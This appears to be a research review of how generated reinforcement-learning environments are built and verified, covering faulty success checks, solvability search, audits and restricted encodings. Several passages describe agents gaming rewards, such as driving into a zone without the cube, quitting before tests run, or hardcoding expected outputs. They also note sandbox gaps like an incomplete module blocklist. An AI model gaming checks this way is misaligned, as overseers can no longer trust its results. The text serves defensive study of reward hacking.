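This robot can't lift, so touching may be a reasonable substitute, but the description still refers to carrying and sorting. If an agent passed the success check, the archive would record that it had learned to carry and sort, and the language model would use that record when proposing later tasks.

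The code has other faults that are harder to notice. The excavator is supposed to swing back and forth through a half circle, but in the code it is a sphere that moves in a full circle and passes through the middle of the metal bin every 20 seconds. The sphere might push scraps against the bin on the way, and the robot would get the points for any of those scraps the robot had touched earlier. The attempt also doesn't end when the robot finishes, so the robot can apparently collect the 100-point bonus again at every step while it waits at the starting point.

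Another fault may appear only on the second attempt, so a test that ran the program once would miss it. The program's `reset` function moves the robot back and clears the flags, but it has no line that moves the debris back, although several of the other printed programs do reposition their objects. Unless the supplied base class restores the debris, a brick left against its bin would earn 11 points on the next attempt as soon as the robot touched it.

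### Does a separate success check help?

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is "less susceptible to reward hacking" (another term for specification gaming) because the check doesn't affect how the agent learns. In their "run forward" example, a robot that collected points for moving its legs on the spot would still fail the check, which tests only how far the robot has travelled.

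In "Construction Site Cleanup", the success check uses the same condition as the 100-point bonus. It reads the "placed" flags, which the reward function sets. Any behaviour that earns the bonus also passes the check, at least at the moment the bonus is awarded. The agent never trains on the check's output, but it trains on the bonus, which tests the same thing. A separate check protects against gaming only if it fails in different cases from the reward, and here the same language model wrote both in one program.

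Errors in the check can also affect the rest of the run, because the check determines which tasks the archive records as learned and which policies later agents can start from.

Faldor and colleagues also print programs from a run in which agents did train, and some of these programs have similar faults. In one, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone in a large arena. The success check measures the distance from the robot to the zone, although the variable that stores it is named for the cube. A robot that ignored the cube and drove into the zone would pass. The reward contains the same mistake. An almost identical task from the same run correctly measures the distance from the cube to the zone, so the language model could write the right check but didn't reliably do it.

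In another program, the robot must push a box against a 2-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The check passes if the robot touches any part of the wall, and the reward gives 10 points for the same contact. A robot could therefore pass and earn the points by driving around the box and bumping into the wall at ground level.

Checks can also be too strict. In a task about toppling dominoes, the check tests whether any domino is moving downwards when the check runs. If the system ran it after the dominoes had settled, a robot that had knocked them all over would fail.

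To find out how often the checks were right, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot's attempts, read the task descriptions and judge whether it had succeeded. The people and the checks agreed 72.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate wrongly passed attempts from wrongly failed ones.

Even the agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, agents passed the check on 16 of 22 tasks, or 72.7%, which is the same as the rate of agreement. If the videos had the same mix, someone who answered "yes" every time would have agreed with the checks just as often. The study is therefore weak evidence that the checks were reliable. The language models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

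### Finding tasks that can't be completed

Broken tasks are easier to find automatically, because the designer doesn't have to decide what the description meant. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how common broken tasks are in generated websites. They used a language model to produce 500 sites, including shops, banks and government services, with 15 to 30 pages each and 6,842 tasks in total. Each task had an instruction and a completion constraint, which tested the site's stored data to determine whether the task had succeeded.

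They looked for a solution to each task with a bounded search:

1. Start from the task's initial state and test the completion constraint.
2. If it isn't met, try every action that the page allows and keep each new state.
3. Repeat from the new states, skipping any that the search has already visited.
4. Stop when a state meets the constraint or the search reaches its limit of 40 steps.

The search found a solution for only 48.6% of the tasks. Some of the others might have longer solutions. But after repairs, Zhang and colleagues found solutions for 94.8%, so faults in the sites probably caused most of the failures.

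One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The shop looked plausible, but the cart page was missing. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed without putting anything in the cart. The completion constraint required an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site could set that status, so no agent could have completed the task.

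#### What the rules missed

Zhang and colleagues first tried fixed rules, which checked for broken links, unreachable pages, invalid data and references to database fields that didn't exist. After these checks, 53.2% of tasks had a solution, an increase of less than five percentage points, but people's success rate on the tasks fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

They then tested the rules against 1,286 defects that people had labelled in 80 sites. When a rule reported a defect, it was right 96.1% of the time, but the rules found only 39.4% of all the defects. A rule can easily detect a missing cart page but is less likely to detect that no sequence of clicks places an order, because every page and database field may be valid by itself.

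The full method added four language-model verifiers, which checked structure, content, consistency between pages and whether each task could be completed. The system repaired the most important faults first, then rechecked the affected parts. The process took an average of 18 minutes per site and found 87.2% of the labelled defects.

The repair process used the same kind of search that produced the 94.8% figure, so the repairs could have been tailoring the sites to that search. To test this, Zhang and colleagues separately wrote a second search program, which found solutions for 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves and judged 91.7% to be executable, so the improvement seems real.

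#### What verification did for training

Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the repaired sites. It completed 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it had not seen. When they left out the verifier that checks whether tasks can be completed, the figure fell to 38.5%.

The policy also did better on WebShop, a separate online shopping benchmark, where it succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, compared with 29.6% for a policy trained on unrepaired sites. Part of this gain came from extra rewards for partial progress. When rewarded only for finishing the task, the policy trained on repaired sites scored 37.2%. On a selection of tasks from WebArena, another web benchmark, the same comparison gave 14.7% against 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

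Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into repaired sites and trained the policy again. Missing buttons and inaccessible forms reduced success the most, because the agent failed whatever it did. Errors in the content, such as placeholder text, were more common but often did little damage.

The search tests whether an agent can satisfy the generated completion constraint, but not whether the constraint matches the instruction. If a designer applied the same method to the cube task in OMNI-EPIC, the search could find that the robot can drive into the zone, and would then classify the task as solvable.

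#### Testing validity without a solver

Searching is practical on a small website, but an agent building a large piece of software may need hours of work and has far too many possible actions to search. The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from existing software. It writes a specification for a Python project, and an agent has to rebuild the whole project from that specification without seeing the original code.

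Let V be the score from the project's tests, O the original code and P₀ the workspace before the agent has done anything. The environment counts as valid if

V(O) = 1 and V(P₀) = 0.

The first condition shows that at least one solution earns full marks, and the second that doing nothing earns no marks. The system needs to run the tests only on these two versions, whereas the attempts the researchers later kept as training examples had a median length of 64 turns. Fan and colleagues use a similar pair of conditions for their terminal tasks.

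The pipeline first produced 169 valid environments from a sample of 500 projects. Letting a language-model agent read the error reports and make up to three repairs raised the number to 347. Most of the increase came from the first repair, so many of the initial failures were probably simple construction mistakes.

A valid environment may still be unfair, because an agent may not be able to find the working solution from the specification. The pipeline partly addresses this by checking that the specification includes every function and class that the original tests import. The repair agent can also change the code, the specification and the tests together. A successful repair therefore shows that the three are consistent, but the agent may have achieved this by making the tests easier.

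"Construction Site Cleanup" would probably pass both conditions, because a robot that somehow delivered every piece would succeed and one that never moved would fail. The fault is in what the program accepts between these extremes.

### Finding checks that accept the wrong thing

To find a mis-specified task, a designer needs to test it with attempts that should fail. For the construction site, a script could push a brick against its bin, knock it away and see whether the program still counted it as placed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means systematically running a success check on many unusual or incorrect answers before training begins. It also recommends comparing the check with a stricter version and inspecting the answers for which the two give different results.

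Fuzzing requires an independent way to know that an answer is wrong. The generator in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gets this by starting from problems it can already solve. It calculates the best possible result and a default result before writing the environment's code. It then runs up to three policies in the finished environment: the best one, a simple one that uses only the visible information, and one that does nothing. If the reward for the best policy doesn't match the earlier calculation, the environment fails the check. In a later audit of ten environments from each of eight families, all 80 passed. The method suits problems with a known solution, which a task like "clean up a construction site" doesn't have.

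In their survey, Li, Jin and colleagues describe systems that test custom rewards with commands known to be correct, and others that compare a language model's verdicts with the true outcomes. Many checks skip this kind of independent comparison. Some researchers, for example, treat an agent's completion of a task as evidence that the environment is valid. But if the task is mis-specified, the agent may have completed it only because the check was wrong.

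Faulty checks are common in software tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct changes and rejected incorrect ones. It also describes an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks in which one agent looked for ways to cheat, another repaired the checks and a third confirmed that honest solutions still worked. The audit found 323 tasks, or 16%, that an agent could pass by cheating. In another project, a similar process reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on a terminal benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%. Even after such repairs, a stronger attacker may find ways to cheat that the first one missed.

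Some faults appear only once training has begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of its training records every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. The developers looked for signs such as an agent reading the grader's files, or large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning points. They also reconstructed what the agent had made in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it did. High scores are a sensible place to look because a flaw that earns many points tends to produce them.

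### Tasks that match their descriptions but are unwanted

A task can pass all these tests and still be one the designer would reject. Suppose a generator produces a website on which the agent must trick a customer into entering a password. The site works, the task has a solution, and the reward matches the description.

Verification may even make a harmful task more effective. Zhang and colleagues list fake phishing workflows among the possible misuses of web agents. Their verifiers check for problems such as missing buttons and contradictory prices, so the repair process could add a missing password field to a phishing page as it would to an ordinary login page.

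The main checks differ in the faults they can find:

| Check | Broken | Mis-specified | Faithful but undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial run | Crashes and obvious errors | Rarely | No |
| Fixed rules for links and data | Some | Rarely | Only if a rule names the content |
| Bounded search for a solution | Most, within the step limit | Only if the check rejects every solution the search can reach | No |
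| Known solution passes, empty one fails | Most | Only if the check rejects the known solution or accepts doing nothing | No |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | Rarely | Yes, for the mistakes the tester tries | No |
| Audits during training | Many | Many, after agents have found them | Only if the auditor looks for them |
| Review of the description | Obvious contradictions | No, unless the reviewer also reads the code | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the problem |

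Even a perfect program checker couldn't screen out unwanted tasks until someone defined which tasks are unwanted. A keyword filter would also reject useful tasks, such as those that train an agent to recognise phishing. The reviewer has to consider what the agent would learn and where it might use that skill.

People can't closely read tens of thousands of descriptions, so designers are likely to have language models do much of this reading. Such judges can be unreliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites one that detected malicious software repairs with 55.4% accuracy. Judging a task from a plain description may be easier than finding malicious code, but the description might leave out some of what the program rewards.

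Designers can also review what agents do in a task. *From Repositories to Training Environments* screened recorded attempts for harmful content and for efforts to get information from outside the task before using them as training examples. It discarded clear violations and sent doubtful cases to a language model, keeping only those the model judged harmless. This screening can keep some unwanted behaviour out of the training data even when the task itself has passed every check. It is harder when an agent learns continuously from its own attempts, because the screening has to happen before each update.

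## Representations between a list of numbers and free code

Designers can avoid some of these checking problems by giving the generator a narrower language than Python. Many systems use encodings that fall between POET's eight numbers and OMNI-EPIC's programs. Each lets the generator vary some parts of an environment and fixes the rest. That choice determines what the designer can check before training and which tasks the generator can never produce.

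### Language models that only choose settings

A designer can keep a short list of numbers like POET's but let a language model choose the values. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a puzzle in which several agents cross a grid with holes. Each agent must reach its own goal without falling into a hole or colliding with another agent, and may wait for others to pass.

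The grids range from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10. For each of these eight sizes, the language model sets three numbers: the share of training puzzles of that size, the fraction of cells that are holes (at most one half), and the share of puzzles in which some agent has to wait. A full description is therefore 24 numbers, and fixed software generates 4,000 puzzles from them.

Qwen3-4B, the small model being trained, also chose the settings. After each round, Chen and colleagues gave it a count of its failures by type and grid size, and it wrote the settings for the next round. It couldn't change the reward or the evaluation puzzles. A bad choice of settings could waste a round of training but couldn't introduce a new kind of goal.

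Chen and colleagues trained the model on puzzles with two agents and tested it on puzzles with more. With three agents, it found valid paths in 51.7% of puzzles, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on one fixed set of random settings. The gains were smaller with four agents (33.1% versus 26.7%) and five (18.7% versus 15.1%). Random settings are a weak comparison, since a designer would normally choose better ones.

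The results also depended heavily on which model chose the settings and what its prompt included. When the untrained version of the model chose them, the three-agent score was 45.2%. When the model in training chose them with a prompt that also described the learning algorithm in detail, the score was 38.8%, lower than with fixed settings. All these versions could produce the same set of puzzles.

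### Editing a map under written constraints

A minimum and a maximum limit one number at a time, so they can't express a condition that depends on several parts of the environment, such as "there must be a route to the goal". *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) lets designers write such conditions themselves.

In their example, a fire engine crosses a grid of road, vegetation, water and burning tiles. The designer lists the kinds of tile, the permitted edits (such as turning a burning tile into road) and the constraints. The constraints include keeping the start, the goal and a water source in place and making sure every map is solvable. The tool makes an edit, checks the constraints, and undoes the edit if it breaks one.

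Each constraint is therefore a hard limit, as long as the designer wrote it correctly. Because the maps are small grids, a program can determine whether a map is solvable, as it can for mazes. The rewards are the same on every map, and no edit can add a second vehicle or a new kind of tile.

Liu and David rate a map's difficulty as

c = 1 − P_E/P,

where P is the number of routes from start to goal that only ever go right or down, and P_E is the number of those that avoid every burning tile. A 4 × 4 grid has C(6, 3) = 20 such routes, so a map that leaves six of them open has a difficulty of 0.7. Their search looks for a set of maps that are spread out along this scale.

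On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent that trained only on the hardest map never reached the goal, while one that trained on six maps in order of difficulty always reached it. Agents that trained on random sequences of six maps succeeded 10% of the time with 10,000 training steps per map, and 63% with 100,000.

Liu and David tried 30 random sequences, and these averages equal 3/30 and 19/30, so each sequence probably either worked completely or failed completely. If so, most random sequences did as well as the generated one when training was long. Liu and David also didn't run the search without the constraints, so the experiment tests how the search selected maps more than it tests the constraints. The difficulty rating was imperfect too. One map with only three burning tiles was rated 0.48, but an agent trained on it alone failed to build up any positive reward.

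### A grammar for goals

The grid puzzles and the fire maps always have the same kind of goal. In XLand, a simulated 3-D world from DeepMind, the description also includes the goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built each goal from simple conditions called predicates in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A predicate states that an object or player is, or isn't, near, on, seeing or holding something. A goal consists of up to three options joined by "or", and each option is one or more predicates joined by "and". For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to see an opponent.

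The reward in state s is

r(s) = max over options i of [min over predicates j of φᵢⱼ(s)],

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true in that state, and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. A player can earn this reward at each of the 900 steps in an attempt. Hide and seek takes two short formulas: see(me, opponent) for the seeker and not see(opponent, me) for the hider.

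About 200 predicates are available. Stooke and colleagues report more than 10³⁷ different two-player games with three options of three predicates each, but the bounds they prove put the number between about 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶.

#### What the grammar lets designers check

Without running the world, designers can work out when a goal gives a reward. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. Each of these predicates can be true or false, which gives four combinations. In one of them neither player gets a reward, so Stooke and colleagues give this game an "exploration difficulty" of 1/4. Of the other three, two reward only one player, so the game's "competitiveness" is 2/3.

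A goal with nine different predicates has at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations of true and false values, few enough for a program to list. The program can therefore detect a pointless goal such as "see the purple sphere or don't see the purple sphere", which gives a reward in every combination. Rice's theorem rules out a method like this for programs in general.

The grammar also makes small changes predictable. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the fraction of combinations in which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. They prove that a game's exploration difficulty can't change by more than the distance between the old game and the new one. A small edit to a Python program has no such guarantee.

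The agent observes the goal's formula, and the reward comes from the same formula, so the goal it sees and the reward can't diverge as they did in OMNI-EPIC's cube task. If the designers had defined "near" badly, the mistake would affect every goal that uses it, but correcting the definition would fix all those goals at once.

Whether a player can reach a goal depends on the layout, the physics and the other players, so knowing when the goal gives a reward isn't enough to tell. For example, a sphere might roll out of reach.

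#### What the grammar leaves out

Each predicate describes only the present moment, so no goal can require a player to visit the blue floor before the red one, or to do something exactly five times. A goal also can't use a relation that isn't on the list, such as breaking an object. The controls, senses and physics never change.

Within these limits, the final agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that Stooke and colleagues had kept out of training. The evaluation tasks used the same grammar as the training tasks, so they don't show what the missing goals would have added. DeepMind later used a successor to XLand to train AdA, the agent whose novelty levelled off after about a month.

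### Programs built around a database

Language models that use software tools need environments with far more detail than a few spatial relations can describe. Several groups therefore have a language model write code, but within a fixed structure.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) starts from a short description of an application, such as an online shop. A language model writes ten tasks that the application's users might want to do. It then designs a database to support those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes tools that read and change them. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. The agent can act only by calling the tools.

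Wang, Xu and colleagues produced 1,000 environments in this way, with 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools, for about $57 per 100 environments. A hundred environments therefore cost less than the usual price of a single task reported in Barber and Denain's interviews, though the generated tasks may not be as good.

An environment averages nearly 2,000 lines of code, so designers can't closely read a thousand of them. The database partly makes up for this because it holds the environment's whole state in tables that a program can inspect, and it can enforce some rules itself. For example, if its design requires every order to belong to an existing customer, it will reject an order without one even when the tool that placed the order has a bug. But this structure doesn't limit what else the Python code does to the host computer, so these environments still need a sandbox.

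The structure suits some applications better than others. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept scenarios in which users create, read, update and delete records, and left out news and other sites that people mainly read. They also excluded logins and tasks that consist only of clicking through pages. A walking robot or a game of skill would fit this structure poorly.

They have a language model judge whether an attempt succeeded, using both the database comparison and a record of what the agent did. They do this because the comparison alone can be wrong when a tool times out or saves only part of a change. This may well reduce errors, but the designer can no longer state the exact rule for success.

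*EnvScaler* works in a similar way on a smaller scale, but starts from existing sets of tasks. *Agent-World* (2026), a separate project from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. An agent with search and browsing tools collects the data from the web, which should make the records more realistic than invented ones. A tool stays in the collection if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests, so some of the remaining tools may fail many tests.

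Both of the larger projects found that training carried over to other tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues report strong generalisation to three tool-use benchmarks after training only in their own environments. *Agent-World*'s two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, beat models from other environment-building projects across 23 benchmarks, and scores on a selection of these rose with the number of training environments. Adding variety within the fixed structure therefore still helped. Both projects tested whole systems, so their results don't isolate the effect of the structure.

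### Writing the solution first

*Agent-World* also has a way to avoid impossible tasks. The system picks a sequence of tool calls, favouring tools that need each other's output, and runs it. A language model then writes the question from the results, so the designer knows that at least one solution exists.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) goes further and decides the solution before the environment exists. Its system starts with a blueprint that lists the steps of a solution, the data it needs, the misleading data to include and the criteria for success, then builds a database to match.

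In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". According to the blueprint, the agent has to select the right deliveries, calculate how many arrived on time and look up the required percentage. In the finished database, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time and the company requires 90%, so the answer is no.

The blueprint also specifies traps for the agent. Eight deliveries belong to a supplier region that changed during the quarter. The company's policies include a threshold of 85%, but it applies to a different measure. Search results come in pages of 50, so an agent that reads only the first page will miss some deliveries.

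The system calculates the correct answer from the finished database instead of using the figures in the blueprint. It also checks that the agent can find everything it needs and that no other answer is equally defensible, and it repairs environments that fail. Designers can separately set how many steps a task takes, how much information the question omits and which traps to include.

Noronha and colleagues compared the difficulty of different sets of tasks by having Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, attempt each task eight times. They called a task hard if its average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8:

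| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| AutoGym, lower setting | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, higher setting | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

Medium tasks matter most for training. AutoGym's lower setting produced almost six times the share of medium tasks that Agent World Model did. The higher setting produced many more hard tasks but far fewer medium ones. These figures measure how difficult the tasks were for one model, not how much a model would learn from them. Still, they suggest that a more rigid procedure can produce a more useful range of tasks than a looser one.

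The method depends on knowing a solution in advance. It suits questions about company records, but it has no obvious way to produce a task that nobody can yet solve, such as finding an algorithm faster than any now in use.

### Keeping worlds to real physics

Clune suggests confining generated worlds to realistic physics. This would restrict how a world behaves but still let a generator vary its landscapes, bodies, machines and tasks. The generator would have fewer worlds to search, and people would understand the agents' skills more easily because they already know how objects fall, roll and collide.

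The restriction would make some tasks awkward to express. Chess and mathematics don't depend on the laws of motion, and neither do most of the software tasks in the database-backed environments.

A physics engine doesn't enforce the restriction by itself, as the bulldozer in OMNI-EPIC's "Construction Site Cleanup" shows. A stricter decoder could accept only a list of objects, masses, joints and motors, and leave all movement to the engine. The decoder could then check some things before the world runs, such as whether two solid objects start in the same place.

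Realistic physics wouldn't restrict rewards, though. A world could obey every law of motion and still give points for pushing someone off a roof.

### Free code with a list of exclusions

A designer can also accept any program that lacks certain features. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to propose short Python programs and to answer questions about them. A task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The model is given part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

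A proposed program and its input must pass three checks:

1. The program runs without an error and returns something.
2. It doesn't use anything on a list of 15 forbidden Python modules and functions.
3. It returns the same output twice in a row.

The model receives a reward of −1 for any proposal that fails these checks, so training discourages only the flaws they detect.

#### What the list covers

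The forbidden items are `random`, `time`, `datetime`, `calendar`, `logging`, `threading`, `multiprocessing`, `pebble`, `subprocess`, `hashlib`, `bcrypt`, `os.sys`, `os.path`, `os.environ` and `sys.exit`. Many of them could make a program's output change from one run to the next, and only some could harm the computer. The list leaves several ordinary hazards open:

| Hazard | Covered by the list? |
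|---|---|
| Results that depend on chance or the time | Mostly |
| Starting other programs | `subprocess` is on the list, but `os.system` isn't |
| Reading private information | `os.environ` is on the list, but a program can read files with `open` |
| Changing or deleting files | No, because `open`, `os.remove` and `shutil` aren't on the list |
| Using the network | No, because `socket` and `urllib` aren't on the list |
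| Filling the memory or running forever | No, these need separate limits |
| Unwanted content | No |

Zhao and colleagues name `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, as an example of an excluded package, but their printed list omits it. Even with a complete list, the check would cover only the program's text. A program can load `subprocess` without containing that word, because Python can assemble a module's name while the program runs.

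As Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure, the program runs before the check for forbidden modules. If the software follows that order, the list of forbidden modules can keep a harmful program out of the training data but can't stop it from running once. They recommend a separate service for safer execution, so the list is better understood as a filter for suitable tasks than as a sandbox.

#### What two runs can miss

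The check for repeatable results is also approximate. Suppose a program gives an unusual answer once in every 100 runs. Two runs differ only if exactly one of them gives the unusual answer, which has a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so the program passes about 98% of the time.

The published code also does both runs in one Python session. Python's built-in `hash` function normally gives different values for the same text in different sessions. A program that returned such a value would pass the check, but the stored answer could be wrong in a later session.

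The requirement excludes tasks that involve chance, such as card games or noisy measurements. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit to keep answers simple to check, and they hope to include random programs later.

Training on the remaining programs still raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though all its training tasks were about code. The new average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people had collected.

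### Learned world models

A designer can also replace written rules with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next from the current state and the agent's action. Google DeepMind's Genie models do this with images, generating worlds that a user can move around in, and language models can do it with text. Li, Jin and colleagues add a third type, which predicts compressed internal states instead of pixels or words.

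*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates environments where other agents can train. It can imitate search engines and live online services, which are impractical to rebuild in code. But designers lose the guarantee that the same action in the same state will have the same result.

Designers who use a learned world model also lose the ability to read the environment's rules. The model is, in a sense, a list of numbers, since its weights determine what it predicts, but nobody chose a meaning for each of its billions of weights, as POET's designers did for their eight numbers. Before training starts, designers can read the prompt and try out a sample of actions, but they can't look up the line of code that determines what happens when a customer asks for a refund.

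Small errors can add up over a long attempt. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured text worlds. If errors were independent, about 60% of 50-step attempts (0.99⁵⁰) would be error-free. *EnvScaler* criticises simulation by language models for lacking a lasting record of the state, and Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that every step may need a call to a large model.

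Li, Jin and colleagues list combining code with neural networks as a direction for future research. In a simulated shop, for example, code could track stock and payments while a language model played the customers. The designer could then check the accounts exactly and would need sampling only to test the conversation.

### Does a narrower representation cost useful variety?

The formats differ in what they leave free and in what a designer can establish before training:

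| Representation | Free to vary | Fixed | Can be checked in advance | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for a puzzle generator | 24 numbers | Rules and reward | Every value | All other kinds of task |
| Map edits with constraints | Positions of tiles | Tile types and rewards | Every written constraint | Goals and objects outside the vocabulary |
| XLand's goal grammar | Layout, objects, goals | Controls, senses, physics | When a goal gives a reward | Sequences and new relations |
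| Database and tools | Records, tools, tasks | How the world stores its state and how the agent acts | Database rules and whether the tools run | Physical and visual worlds |
| Blueprint first | Data, questions, traps | A known solution must exist | That the known solution works | Tasks nobody can yet solve |
| Realistic physics | Bodies, objects, goals | Laws of motion | Some physical faults | Mathematics and software |
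| Python with exclusions | Most short programs | Form of the task | Forbidden names and errors in trial runs | Tasks involving chance |
| Learned world model | Whatever the network can simulate | Weights and type of output | The prompt and sample runs | Readable rules and repeatable results |

Two experiments restricted the training tasks while keeping the rest of the system the same, and performance fell in both. Mitsides and colleagues' goal-only version of DiCode lost most of the full system's gain. Zhao and colleagues trained their general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model on fewer types of task. Its average score was 46.8 with all three types, 43.8 without the type in which it writes programs from examples, and 43.3 when it only predicted outputs.

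Restricting the generator can also help. Dennis and colleagues' wider maze encoding produced much weaker agents than their narrower one, and AutoGym's procedure, which is stricter than Agent World Model's, produced more tasks of medium difficulty. In both cases, the tasks that the narrower method excluded were probably mostly impossible or too easy.

None of these comparisons tests a structured format against unrestricted code. To do that, researchers could use one language model to write environments in both a database format and free Python, with the same budget for each, and then train identical agents on each set. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a version without their list of exclusions, so any loss from those exclusions is unknown.

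The evidence supports restricting the parts of an environment that teach the agent little. Blocking access to files and the network, or keeping the state in a database, probably removes few useful lessons and makes faults easier to find. Limits on starting states, mechanics or types of reasoning are more likely to remove useful lessons.

This approach works less well for keeping out harmful tasks. The grid puzzles and fire maps exclude fraud only because they exclude nearly everything outside one small game. A database-backed shop is useful because it resembles a real one, but a language model can write a task about deceiving customers in the same format as one about refunding them.

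## Whether agents trained on less bounded tasks are less safe

A generator that can write a task about deceiving customers won't necessarily write one, and an agent that trains on such a task won't necessarily deceive anyone afterwards. It takes four premises to get from a wider encoding to a less safe agent:

1. Some of the tasks that a wide encoding can express teach harmful skills or habits.
2. A generator that writes code will propose some of these tasks.
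3. Filters will let some of them through to training.
4. What the agent learns from them will affect its behaviour outside training.

This argument is a reconstruction from several papers, and the one about fixed parameters as an accidental safeguard is also a reconstruction. The first three premises are easy to support for tasks with faulty rewards, but harder for tasks whose stated goal is harmful. Most of the doubt is about the fourth premise.

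### What a task can teach

A harmful skill is an ability an agent could use to hurt people, such as breaking into a computer. A harmful habit is a tendency to behave badly, such as cheating whenever a check allows it.

Wider encodings add harmful skills to those an agent can learn. An environment with a database and an email tool could teach a language model to write a phishing email, which no POET course can teach a walker. Hughes and colleagues warn that undirected open-ended systems could create knowledge with both good and dangerous uses. They note that the leading systems of 2024 worked only in narrow simulations, and expect the danger to grow as agents train in broader simulations or act in the real world.

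What a task teaches depends on what it rewards as well as on its content. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes environments that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models to be harmless. In most of them, a user makes a harmful request or tries to persuade the model to break its rules. Rewarding the model for helping with the same requests would teach it to be harmful instead.

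Agents can learn harmful habits even from a narrow encoding. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) taught a language model to cheat with a fixed set of 103 programming problems. They made the test cases incorrect but left ways around them, such as quitting before any test ran or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The prompt hinted at these tricks, and the models that learned them were soon cheating in nearly every attempt. Agents in hide-and-seek had also found unintended solutions in a fixed world, without any hints.

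For habits, then, a wider encoding mainly adds more rewards and checks that can be wrong.

### Whether a generator would propose such tasks

Some generated tasks have faulty rewards. For example, OMNI-EPIC's language model wrote a cube-pushing task that a robot could pass by driving into the target zone without the cube. The task was harmless, but a robot that learned to pass it this way would have learned to ignore the instruction.

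It is less clear how often a generator would write a task with a harmful goal. Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, and such a model may refuse to write an environment that rewards fraud. Refusal isn't guaranteed, so a long run could still contain a few such tasks.

Refusal also covers only part of the problem. A designer who wants some tasks that look harmful, such as practice in finding security flaws, would have to relax the refusals. Refusals would not stop a model from writing an ordinary task, such as sorting debris, with code that rewards the wrong thing.

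#### Control through incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why designers have trouble predicting what an open-ended search will produce. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

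Biological evolution shows how far an agent's goals can diverge from the incentive that shaped them. Evolution's explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, yet people pursue food and sex for their own sake. Hunger kept their ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

In most machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about what will eventually produce something good. OMNI-EPIC favours tasks that are learnable and interestingly new, which is at best an indirect route to a capable and safe agent. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy.

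They suggest that agents might sometimes be better for departing from the search's incentives, just as humans care about justice and creativity partly because they don't devote themselves entirely to having descendants. But a designer can't count on that. The biological evidence is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused widespread ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

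Clune had raised a related worry in *AI-GAs* the year before, that producing general AI with little human design could leave people with a system they don't understand.

#### Testing the effect of an encoding

Ecoffet and colleagues call for experiments on how changes to a search's incentives or encoding affect what it discovers. They want researchers to start with systems too weak to cause harm, before anyone has to control a powerful one. One proposed experiment would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies produced very different agents, a designer could predict little from the starting conditions.

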